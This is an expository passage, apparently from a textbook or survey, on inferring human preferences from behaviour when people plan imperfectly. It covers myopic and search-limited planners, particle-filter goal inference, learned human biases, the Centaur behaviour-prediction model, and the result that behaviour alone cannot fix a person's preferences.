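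The textbook describes two kinds of myopic agent. A *reward-myopic* agent acts as if time will run out after a fixed number of steps, and makes a new plan at every step. If it looks five steps ahead, its first action aims for the most reward by step 5 and its second for the most reward by step 6. This works when what is good in the short term is also good in the long term. It can fail when the agent has to climb a mountain, because the climb may get more and more exhausting until the summit.

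An *update-myopic* agent takes all future rewards into account but assumes that it will soon stop learning. Suppose Nadia is in a foreign city and knows of a restaurant of quality 3. Two other restaurants stand side by side a few blocks further on. One has quality 5 and the other has quality 0, but she doesn't know which is which. She could find out by looking through the windows. If she ignores this when planning, each of the two has an expected quality of 2.5, so she chooses the restaurant she knows.

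An observer who assumes perfect planning can misread such people badly. In another of the textbook's examples, a person chooses repeatedly between two options. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time, worth 20 points, or nothing every time, and the person thinks that champagne has a probability of 0.3. Let u be the value of chocolate and N the number of choices. Sticking with chocolate is worth uN. Trying the unknown option first, and going back to chocolate if it gives nothing, is worth

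0.3 × 20N + 0.7 × u(N − 1)

A perfect planner who starts with chocolate must therefore value it at more than 9.2 points if there are two choices to make, and at more than 16.2 if there are ten. Someone who looks only one step ahead will choose chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6, however many choices there are. In the textbook's simulations, an observer who assumed perfect planning inferred a higher value for chocolate as the number of choices grew. An observer who allowed for short-sightedness inferred a lower value, because short-sightedness could also explain the person's lack of curiosity.

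Kumar reports that the workshop paper found such mistakes "can get arbitrarily bad". In the champagne example, with a 1 per cent chance of champagne and 1,000 choices, someone who looks one step ahead will choose chocolate if it is worth more than 0.2 points. An observer who assumes perfect planning will conclude that the chocolate is worth more than 18 points. With rarer champagne and more choices, the ratio between these numbers can grow without limit. Short-sighted behaviour can also be unusually informative, as Chan and colleagues found, but only if the observer models it correctly.

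### A key spent too early

If a purely reward-myopic agent looks five steps ahead and the only reward is forty steps away, every direction looks equally good, so it has trouble getting started. People usually have some idea of which way to go. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled agents that search a limited number of possibilities and use a rough estimate of how far they still have to go.

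One test problem is a maze with locked doors, keys and three coloured gems. Each key can be used only once. Suppose an agent has one key and wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. Two more keys are behind a third door in the opposite direction. The agent should use its key on the third door, collect the two keys behind it, and come back for the gem. If it opens the first door to the gem instead, it will be stuck in front of the second.

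The agent in the model searches by examining possible future states one at a time. For each state s, it adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, h(s):

f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

It then picks the next state to examine with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ). When γ is small, it nearly always examines the state with the lowest f(s). This is a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm.

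Suppose the first door to the blue gem is four steps away and the gem is five steps beyond it. If the estimate h ignores doors, opening the first door has a total of 4 + 5 = 9. If the third door is six steps the other way, going there has a total of 6 + 15 = 21. The agent therefore starts by exploring plans that open the first door. With enough time, it would find that it had no key left for the second door and consider the alternative. If it stops before then, it is left with a promising-looking plan through the first door.

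The agent stops searching when it reaches the goal or has examined η states. It draws this *search budget* η at random each time it plans. The budget averages 38 states with the settings that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used to generate imperfect behaviour, while the key-and-gem puzzles have about 100,000 states. The agent then follows its partial plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and plans again with a new budget.

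Softmax noise explains the wasted key poorly. In a softmax model, the agent knows the full value of every action, so opening the first door would be a serious mistake for an agent that wants the blue gem. An observer who assumes softmax will therefore tend to infer that the agent wants a different gem, even though opening that door was its clearest attempt to reach the blue one.

### Guessing the plan as it unfolds

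Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer the goal with an algorithm called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, or SIPS. It is a particle filter, like the one Zhu and colleagues used for forgetful agents, but each particle in SIPS consists of a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it.

The observer draws each particle's goal from a prior and gives every particle the same weight. When the agent moves, the algorithm checks whether each particle's plan already covers the new situation. If not, it draws a search budget and extends the plan as the agent is assumed to. It then compares each particle's predicted position with the agent's observed position, and reduces the weight of particles whose predictions were poor. The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles with that goal.

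Suppose there are ten particles for each gem, and the agent opens the first door to the blue gem. If six blue particles, one red and no yellow predicted this, the probability of blue is 6/7, or about 0.86. The blue particles that waste the key have small budgets, so the observer can explain the mistake and still infer that the agent wants the blue gem.

If a few particles come to hold nearly all the weight, the algorithm discards unlikely particles and copies likely ones. It can also propose a new goal close to where the agent is, or revise a plan from around the point where the plan stopped matching the agent's path. These revisions let the algorithm bring back a goal it discarded too soon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left these revisions out of their main accuracy tests, where ten particles per goal were enough.

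This saves a lot of computation, since most particles already have a plan for the next step. Ordinary Bayesian IRL has to work out what the agent would do in every situation for every possible goal before it can start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with this method on four problems. They also tested a version of Bayesian IRL that was given the agent's whole path in advance, which would be impossible in practice, so that it could focus on the states along that path. The table shows how often each method's top guess was right three-quarters of the way along the path, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

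| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, path known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 0.67 (2.55 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.86 (0.12 s) |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.01 s) |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 0.91 (4.15 s) | 0.56 (63.6 s) | 0.96 (2.12 s) |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 0.87 (28.0 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.00 s) |

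On the key-and-gem and server problems, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance because it could not finish its planning calculations. On the taxi problem, which has only 125 states, it was faster and more accurate than SIPS. The table is therefore stronger evidence for the speed of SIPS than for its model of the agent. When Bayesian IRL was given the full path, its top guess at this stage was right more often than SIPS's on all four problems. But after a quarter of the path in the key-and-gem puzzles, SIPS was right 74 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for Bayesian IRL.

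The paths also came from simulated agents, which planned either perfectly or exactly as SIPS assumes. In a smaller test with paths from five real people, SIPS was right in 79 per cent of the key-and-gem cases and 73 per cent of the spelling cases. This is encouraging, because the algorithm had no information about how those people planned. But accuracy on the spelling problem fell to 43 per cent when simulated agents used a much cruder estimate of the remaining distance, partly because those agents behaved almost randomly.

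### Recognising a failed plan

People seem to understand this kind of failure easily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess an agent's goal at several points along ten paths, six of which included a detour or a failure. Their average guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with the path known.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports larger experiments and adds two other kinds of mistake. An agent could slip and do something it had not planned, or it could temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In the paper's example, someone leaves the house without their keys. They may have taken a step by accident if they turn back right after it, but they probably planned badly if they only turn back at the bus stop.

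A rough calculation shows why noise is a poor explanation of the second case. If each step in the wrong direction is an independent slip with probability 0.1, ten in a row have a probability of one in ten billion. If a single bad plan with probability 0.1 produces all ten steps, their combined probability is 0.1.

In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 paths through key-and-gem mazes and chose the gem or gems that seemed most likely to be the goal. They earned more money for better guesses. In one path, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors to the red gem and gets stuck. People identified the red gem as soon as the agent opened the first door, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The model with bad plans and slips did the same. The softmax model then lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, because the agent could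 still reach the yellow gem without a key.

Across all 16 paths, the full model's guesses had a correlation of 0.87 with people's. On the paths where the agent had taken a few wrong steps by accident, models with no planning limits matched people slightly better. Noise is therefore a reasonable way to model slips, and the full model needs both noise and planning limits. Alanqary and colleagues had tuned each model to fit the human answers, which could favour a more flexible model, but the full model also did better at almost all the other settings they tried.

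In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the agent stacked "paer", people recognised that it meant "pear" before it corrected itself. Limited search would not explain this mistake, because the agent perfectly carried out a plan for a misspelled word.

### Inferring how long someone thinks

Jacob and colleagues give another reason why noise can't stand in for limited planning. Suppose an agent can walk to a blue star or an orange one, and chooses the orange star when both are easy to find. If the walls are changed so that the route to the orange star is harder to work out but the same length, the agent goes to the blue star instead. Softmax predicts the same choice in both mazes, because it depends only on how good each option really is, and that hasn't changed.

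Jacob and colleagues treat the agent's thinking time as an unknown budget β and average over its possible values:

P(a | s) = Σ P(β) × P(a | s, R, β)

The observer learns the reward function R and the distribution of budgets together. This is practical for any planning procedure that works in small steps and can give an answer whenever it stops. The observer runs the procedure once, up to the longest budget, and records its answer at each shorter budget. Considering every budget up to 20 therefore takes no longer than considering 20 alone.

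The researchers first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the observer knew neither these numbers nor the value of each exit. The method predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model. It inferred the number of steps each agent looked ahead almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from the values it inferred for the exits.

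They then used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour and another picks it out from three. Here the budget is the number of times a speaker reasons about how the listener will understand a description. A speaker who skips this reasoning may say "purple" when two of the colours are purple. With players grouped by skill, their model identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for a softmax version. With rounds grouped by difficulty, their model scored 82.7 per cent, slightly worse than softmax at 83.5 and a model with no such reasoning at 83.3. The inferred budgets made sense, since the weakest players appeared to take descriptions literally and stronger players sometimes reasoned about the listener. But knowing the budgets hardly helped the observer work out what speakers meant.

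The results for chess were similar. Using about 75,000 moves by players of known strength, the model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 43.77 per cent for an earlier method that adjusts how players explore possible moves. A model that imitated players without any search scored 42.06 per cent. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move, as expected if they measure thinking. But the researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win, so this experiment did not test whether a budget helps infer an unknown goal.

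### Looking further ahead in some places

A person's foresight can also change from moment to moment. A pedestrian may think further ahead on an empty pavement than in front of a lorry. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a method that allows for this, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

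Kim and colleagues started from adversarial IRL, in which a computer learns a policy and a reward function together. The policy learns to imitate the participants, and the reward function helps a classifier distinguish the policy's actions from theirs. They trained several policies with one shared reward function. In the road-crossing task, the four policies counted rewards explicitly over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and used a learned estimate of later rewards. In the highway task, the policies covered between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. A separate program called a router then learned how much weight to give each policy in each situation to match the participants' actions.

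The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's in episodes not used for training.

| Model | Crossing the road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, same weights throughout an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several depths, weights vary with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Imitation without a reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

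In the road-crossing task, using one fixed planning depth achieved more than half of the improvement over standard adversarial IRL. Letting the depth vary with the situation helped further in both tasks. Plain imitation still predicted people's actions best, which is unsurprising because its only purpose is to reproduce them.

The inferred reward matters more than these scores for finding out what people want. Kim and colleagues found that their reward function had an average correlation of about 0.75 with the one from standard adversarial IRL in the road-crossing task, and 0.86 in the highway task. Two training runs of the same method correlated only slightly more strongly, at about 0.80 to 0.88. So the more realistic planner seems to have changed the inferred preferences only a little, though it improved the predictions a good deal. The study could not show which reward function was closer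 to what the participants wanted.

Kim and colleagues also looked for links with personality. In the road-crossing task, people whose inferred depth varied more reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.295, p = 0.033), but the link was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. More impulsive drivers shifted more towards deeper planning when close to the vehicle ahead. Among pedestrians, the relationship was in the opposite direction and not significant. The researchers suggest that impulsive people in both tasks make the usual adjustment more strongly, but the measured shift on the highway was only weakly reproducible between training runs. It would be premature to use these depths to describe an individual.

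### Short-sighted or impatient

Suppose Nadia can have 4 points in two steps or 10 points in eight steps, and takes the 4. She may not have looked far enough ahead to notice the 10, or she may have noticed it but cared little about rewards that far away. If she looks only five steps ahead, she counts the first reward in full and misses the second. If she looks all the way ahead but discounts exponentially with γ = 0.8, the first is worth 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 to her and the second is worth 10 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 1.68. Both explanations predict the same choice, so watching her repeat it would not show which is correct.

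This difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. She would probably be glad to hear about the larger reward if she had overlooked it, but a reminder would only be a nuisance if she had already decided it wasn't worth the wait.

Changing the rewards can distinguish the explanations. If the later reward rises to 20 points, the discounter values it at about 3.4 and switches to it. Someone who looks only five steps ahead will take the 4 points even if the later reward is 1,000. Kim and colleagues similarly prove that, in their own method, cutting off the explicit sum of rewards is not equivalent to changing an exponential discount rate.

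Hyperbolic discounting is easier to confuse with a short horizon. The textbook notes that naive hyperbolic discounters and reward-myopic agents both focus on short-term rewards, keep revising their plans, and are wrong about what they will do later. But their changes of mind can go in opposite directions. In the earlier choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 days, the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 at first prefers the 110, then switches to the 100 when it gets close. Someone who looks exactly 30 days ahead at first sees only the 100 and prefers it, then switches to the 110 a day later, when it comes into view.

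These tests work best if the planning horizon has a definite cutoff, and real people's horizons may not. Zhi-Xuan's and Kim's agents both have a rough estimate of what lies beyond their explicit planning. Such an agent might respond to a 1,000-point reward even if it did not know how to reach it, and would then look more like a discounter. A more revealing test may be to change how hard the distant reward is to find while keeping its size and delay the same, as in the example of the two stars. Someone who cares little about the future should behave the same way in both mazes, provided that thinking about the route takes no effort.

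That last condition may not hold, because thinking takes effort. Felso, Jain and Lieder, in *Measuring the costs of planning*, suggest that people may seem biased towards the present because planning gets harder the further ahead they look. On this view, Nadia may care about the 10 points and still reasonably decide not to search for them. Felso and colleagues use Bayesian IRL to estimate how much effort planning takes for each person.

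Their approach uses more than people's final choices. In a doctoral dissertation, Felso describes using a process-tracing task called Mouselab-MDP, which records what information people uncover as they plan. If Nadia never uncovers the later reward, her choice is weak evidence of how much she would value it. If she uncovers it and still takes the 4 points, impatience becomes a better explanation. Felso also ran an experiment that changed the cost of planning, so researchers can check whether their estimates of that cost change as they should.

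## Learning how people plan from data

The models described so far can recognise only the faults their designers wrote into them, and nobody has a complete list of human faults. One alternative is to leave the planner unspecified and train a flexible model, such as a neural network, to learn it from examples of what people do.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) test this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. An observer who assumes that the student's mistakes are random can't tell this student from one who overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student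 enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

### What the observer still has to assume

Even this approach needs assumptions, because if the planner could be any rule, every reward function would fit the behaviour equally well. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. If Nadia exaggerates the risk of rain when she walks to lunch, she should also exaggerate it when she walks to the dentist. Each task then provides evidence about the same planner. They admit that this is a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks.

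Observing behaviour is not enough to determine both what a person wants and how they plan. Someone who skilfully maximises their rewards behaves exactly like someone whose rewards all have the opposite sign and who skilfully minimises them. An observer who chose the wrong explanation would try to bring about what the person most wanted to prevent.

Shah and colleagues tried two ways to rule this out. One was to assume that the person plans near-optimally. The other was to assume that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks and can learn from those tasks how the person plans.

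### Twelve simulated people

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with walls. Seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and a move sometimes failed and took the agent sideways. Shah and colleagues created five biased agents by altering the calculation a perfect planner would use.

| Agent | Bias | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Discounts hyperbolically and does not foresee its changes of mind | Sets out for a large reward and stops at a smaller one on the way |
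| Sophisticated | Discounts hyperbolically and foresees its changes of mind | Takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the smaller reward |
| Overconfident | Thinks its moves are more reliable than they are | Takes the shortest path, close to large penalties |
| Underconfident | Thinks its moves are less reliable than they are | Makes a long detour around penalties it would probably have missed |
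| Myopic | Plans only a few steps ahead | Goes to a nearby reward and never considers the best one |

They added an agent that planned perfectly, and then made a second version of all six that chose its moves with softmax noise.

### Training a planner and running it backwards

The observer's model of the planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose structure imitates the Bellman update. Chan and colleagues altered the same calculation to create their biased planners. The network receives a map and a reward for each square. In each round, it updates the value of every square, using weights learned from data in place of the true transition probabilities. After ten rounds, it converts the values into a probability for each move.

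To learn the planner, the observer holds the rewards fixed and adjusts the weights until the network assigns high probability to the agent's moves. For an overconfident agent, the best weights should treat moves as more reliable than they are. To infer rewards, the observer holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards. Both steps use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that most reduces the prediction error.

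Suppose Nadia can walk to a near prize worth N points or a far prize worth F. In tasks where the observer knows the rewards, she tends to choose the far prize only when it is worth more than twice as much as the near one. The observer therefore learns the planner

P(far) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(F − 2N)))

In a new task with unknown rewards, she goes to the far prize. If the observer first guesses that both prizes are worth 4 points, the planner gives her choice a probability of only 0.02. Gradient descent raises the far prize's value and lowers the near prize's twice as fast, so one step of size 1 changes them to about 4.98 and 2.04 and raises the probability to 0.71. If the observer had assumed she weighted both prizes equally, the same step would have produced 4.5 and 3.5, with a probability of 0.73. The observer who has learned her bias therefore infers a much stronger preference for the far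 prize from the same choice.

Shah and colleagues built two algorithms from these steps. The known-rewards algorithm learns the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind another 1,000. The near-optimal algorithm is given 8,000 policies without their rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on 7,000 simulated examples and uses this network to make a first estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Starting from a perfect planner is meant to steer the algorithm away from explanations in which the agent tries to minimise its reward.

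### What learning the bias gained and lost

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the true reward this planner earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either a perfect planner or a softmax planner, then inferred rewards without learning anything more about the agent. Finally, they replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

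| Method | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, perfect planning assumed | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, softmax assumed | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, planner and rewards learned together | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation, near-perfect planning assumed | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

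Both learning algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption. The gains were largest for the noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the noisy sophisticated agent, the known-rewards algorithm recovered 98.8 per cent of the reward, compared with 74.5 per cent for the network that assumed softmax. But for the noisy overconfident agent, the known-rewards algorithm did worse than the softmax network, recovering 79.2 per cent compared with 84.1 per cent.

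Using a neural network also lost a lot of reward. When the agent planned perfectly, the exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward and the known-rewards algorithm only 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. That seems too strong for the overall averages, since the known-rewards algorithm beat the softmax assumption by 9.8 points and the loss was about 11, but it is fair for the results without noise. In those results, learning the bias gained almost nothing over assuming perfect planning with the same network, while the exact calculation scored about nine points higher, even though it modelled five of the six agents incorrectly.

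The wrong assumption may have done so little harm partly because the test was easy to score well on. As Shah and colleagues point out, an agent reveals the best square by eventually reaching it, and a perfect planner can earn nearly the maximum by going there and staying. An observer could be wrong about most of the other squares and still do well. The exact calculation did badly with noisy agents, scoring only 8.7 for the one whose only fault was noise. The comparison did not include an exact planner designed for noisy agents, which might have done better than all of these methods.

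These were also very favourable conditions for learning. The observer had thousands of complete policies, each showing what the agent would do on every square, and all of them came from the same unchanging planner. A real person would provide far less data.

### Good predictions from the wrong rewards

Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without first training the network to plan well. They then moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how well each method predicted the agent's moves. Learning them together this way gave the best predictions for all twelve agents, with 62 to 73 per cent accuracy. But a planner that used the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. This figure was the same for every agent, which suggests that the inferred rewards were barely related to what the agents wanted.

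For the perfect planner without noise, by contrast, the exact calculation predicted only 26 per cent of moves but recovered 98 per cent of the reward. Several moves from a square are often equally good, so an observer can know an agent's preferences and still guess the wrong move.

These results support Steinhardt and Evans's warning against choosing a model of a person by its predictions alone. When the planner and the rewards are both learned, the planner's weights can compensate for errors in the rewards. Together they then predict behaviour well, but the rewards are meaningless with a different planner.

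### Better planners, or no planner

Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as neural planners did, and neural planners have since improved a great deal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that the original value iteration network solved well under 40 per cent of mazes with 100 by 100 squares. It had too few rounds to plan long routes, and it used the same weights everywhere, even though walking into a wall has a different result from walking into an open square. Having too few rounds may also have limited Shah and colleagues' network, which had ten, because a walk between opposite corners of their grid takes at least 26 steps.

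The new network chooses different weights for each square based on the map. To make very deep networks trainable, Wang and colleagues also check the answers of intermediate rounds during training, starting from the round at which the network should be able to solve a route as long as the example. With 5,000 rounds, the network solved nearly all of the large mazes. However, it learned from examples of the shortest route, and the experiments did not test whether it could learn a biased person's planner or whether an observer could accurately infer rewards by running 5,000 rounds backwards.

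Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the problem by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. The network learns from pairs of behaviour and known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum score and matched or beat the known-rewards algorithm for every kind of agent. They suggest that the older method suffered because it had to approximate the planner and then infer rewards by inverting that approximation.

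They also tested their method on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrations ended no closer to the goal than they started.

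This works because a consistent mistake can be as informative as a correct action. If an arm always reaches directly opposite the goal, the network can learn to reverse the direction. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method's estimate approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. But the method requires the people it is used on to behave like those in its training data. Someone with a new bias could make its estimates as wrong as those of any other misspecified model.

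The method also needs a lot of data with known rewards. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. The score on the pick-and-place task fell from 0.78 to 0.02 with 80 tasks, 100 labelled states per task, and demonstrations that circled around the wrong place. The labels were easy to get because all the demonstrators were simulated, but they would be harder to get for real people.

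### Ten million human choices

There is far more data on what people choose than on what they want. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out as text. They built a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

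In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models, which means that it typically gave the option the person chose a probability of about 64 per cent, while they gave it about 57 per cent. Centaur also predicted choices better than those models when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a two-option game.

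Some researchers suspected that Centaur was mainly exploiting patterns in people's earlier answers, such as a tendency to repeat them. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. In two of the experiments, it outperformed those models even when it was given only the earlier choices, although it always did best with the full text.

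*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports a broader test on smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over guessing without the instructions. When vague phrases such as "some points" replaced the details of what people saw and the results they got, the models did worse than guessing. This is good evidence that such models usually rely on the content of an experiment as well as on habits in people's answers. They are less reliable on new experiments. In a test on 18 of these, only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untrained model.

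Even a perfect version of Centaur would only predict people's choices, so it would not be an inverse reinforcement learner. The planner that Shah and colleagues trained takes a reward function and returns a policy, so an observer can search for the reward function that produces the observed policy. Centaur predicts the probability of each choice from a description of the situation, without a separate input for what the person wants. If it learned from thousands of people like Nadia that she will press snooze with probability 0.9, that prediction would be equally accurate whether she enjoys the extra sleep or regrets it.

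An observer could write possible goals into the text and check which one makes a person's behaviour most probable. That would require a model that had learned how people with different goals behave, and the training data are poorly suited to this. Oh and Gobet point out that no individual appears in more than one experiment. The data therefore can't show whether a person plans the same way in different tasks, which is the assumption Shah and colleagues started from.

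### Do language models expect people to be rational?

General-purpose language models are trained on a great deal of text about people, so they might already model human planning well. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using 9,831 choices between gambles, such as 5 dollars for certain or a 50 per cent chance of 10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers that were closer to what humans had chosen.

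They then tested inference in the other direction. The models saw someone choose between bundles of sweets and had to judge how strongly each choice suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97, but people's own rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes others choose almost rationally. People seem to expect more rationality from each other than they show. A language model can therefore agree with human judges about what someone wants because it makes the same mistake, which is a further reason not to treat human judgements as a gold standard.

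Liu and colleagues used models from early 2024. More recent studies have mostly examined language models' own choices, which may differ from the choices they predict people will make. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains when they have no instructions about how to choose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may partly explain such differences. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that this training makes models of many kinds and sizes behave less like people.

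### Using predictions to find a missing bias

Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and specifying every bias by hand. One option is to learn a person's habits from data but keep an explicit reward function. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a study of AI assistants that help people without being told their goals, includes a human model of this kind. The model first learns to imitate people, then searches for actions that earn more reward while staying close to what people usually do. Because the reward is a separate input, an observer can change it and see how the predicted behaviour changes.

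Researchers can also use a strong predictor to find what a simpler model has missed. Binz and colleagues did this with an experiment in which people compared two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model suggested that people chose the product with more positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert in a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

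The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. This improved the model's score on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. Unlike Centaur, the new model is simple enough for a researcher to see how people combine the ratings. The better fit doesn't show whether people are right to give the most reliable expert that much weight.

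## Why behaviour alone does not fix the preferences

Paul Christiano (2015) argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that finding out what a person wants would take more than calculation, even with complete knowledge of their behaviour. The same would apply to Nadia if a successor to Centaur could predict every choice she would ever make. Christiano imagined giving an observer unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered this problem wide open, and thought it would remain very hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

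The table includes Nadia's mistakes along with everything else she does, so an assistant that copied it would press snooze on nine mornings out of ten. To do better than she does, the assistant has to know which entries to change. A more accurate model of her behaviour can't help, because the table already describes her behaviour perfectly. Only a model of her mistakes can help, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair". A rough model may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't help either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what he wants an assistant to pursue.

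Christiano gave reasons to think the problem is hard, but no proof. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the table alone cannot determine the preferences, because it is compatible with every possible reward function. They also argued that preferring simpler explanations, which resolves many similar problems in science, does not help here. This argument is more contentious than the proof, and longer, since the proof takes only one line.

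### Three explanations for one snooze

A simple model of Nadia's morning has one state, in which the alarm is ringing, and two actions, snoozing and getting up. Suppose she always snoozes. Let R be the reward function that gives 1 point for snoozing and 0 for getting up.

| Planner | Reward function | Points for snoozing | Points for getting up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the most points | R | 1 | 0 | Snoozes |
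| Picks the action with the fewest points | −R | −1 | 0 | Snoozes |
| Always snoozes, whatever the points | Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | Snoozes |

All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and there is nothing else to observe, but they differ on how an assistant should help her. If her reward function is R and she maximises it, the assistant should let her sleep. If it is −R and she minimises it, the assistant should get her out of bed. If it is zero everywhere, nothing the assistant does matters to her.

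A larger world does not remove the ambiguity. A skilled minimiser of −R behaves exactly like a skilled maximiser of R, so moving Nadia's alarm across the room would not tell us which one she is. Rohin Shah said on the podcast AXRP (2020) that learning a planner and a reward function together without further assumptions gives "nonsense", as it did in his own experiment.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider pairs (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if the planner turns R into π, written p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes the pair compatible with π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, if a planner can produce a policy, some reward function makes it do so. The proof covers policies without randomness that depend only on the present state, but a state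 can include the person's whole history, so the result also applies to people who learn or forget.

This ambiguity is much worse than what remains when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, for a softmax agent with known transitions and a known discount factor, unlimited data determine the reward up to potential shaping. When the planner is unknown, the observer can't tell even from unlimited data whether Nadia likes snoozing.

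Bayes' rule shows where an observer's confidence comes from in such a case. Suppose the observer thinks Nadia picks the best action with probability q and the worst with probability 1 − q, and gives R and −R equal prior probability. She snoozes if she has reward function R and picks the best action, which has probability 0.5q, or if she has −R and picks the worst, which has probability 0.5(1 − q). These add up to 0.5, so the probability that she prefers snoozing is

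0.5q / 0.5 = q

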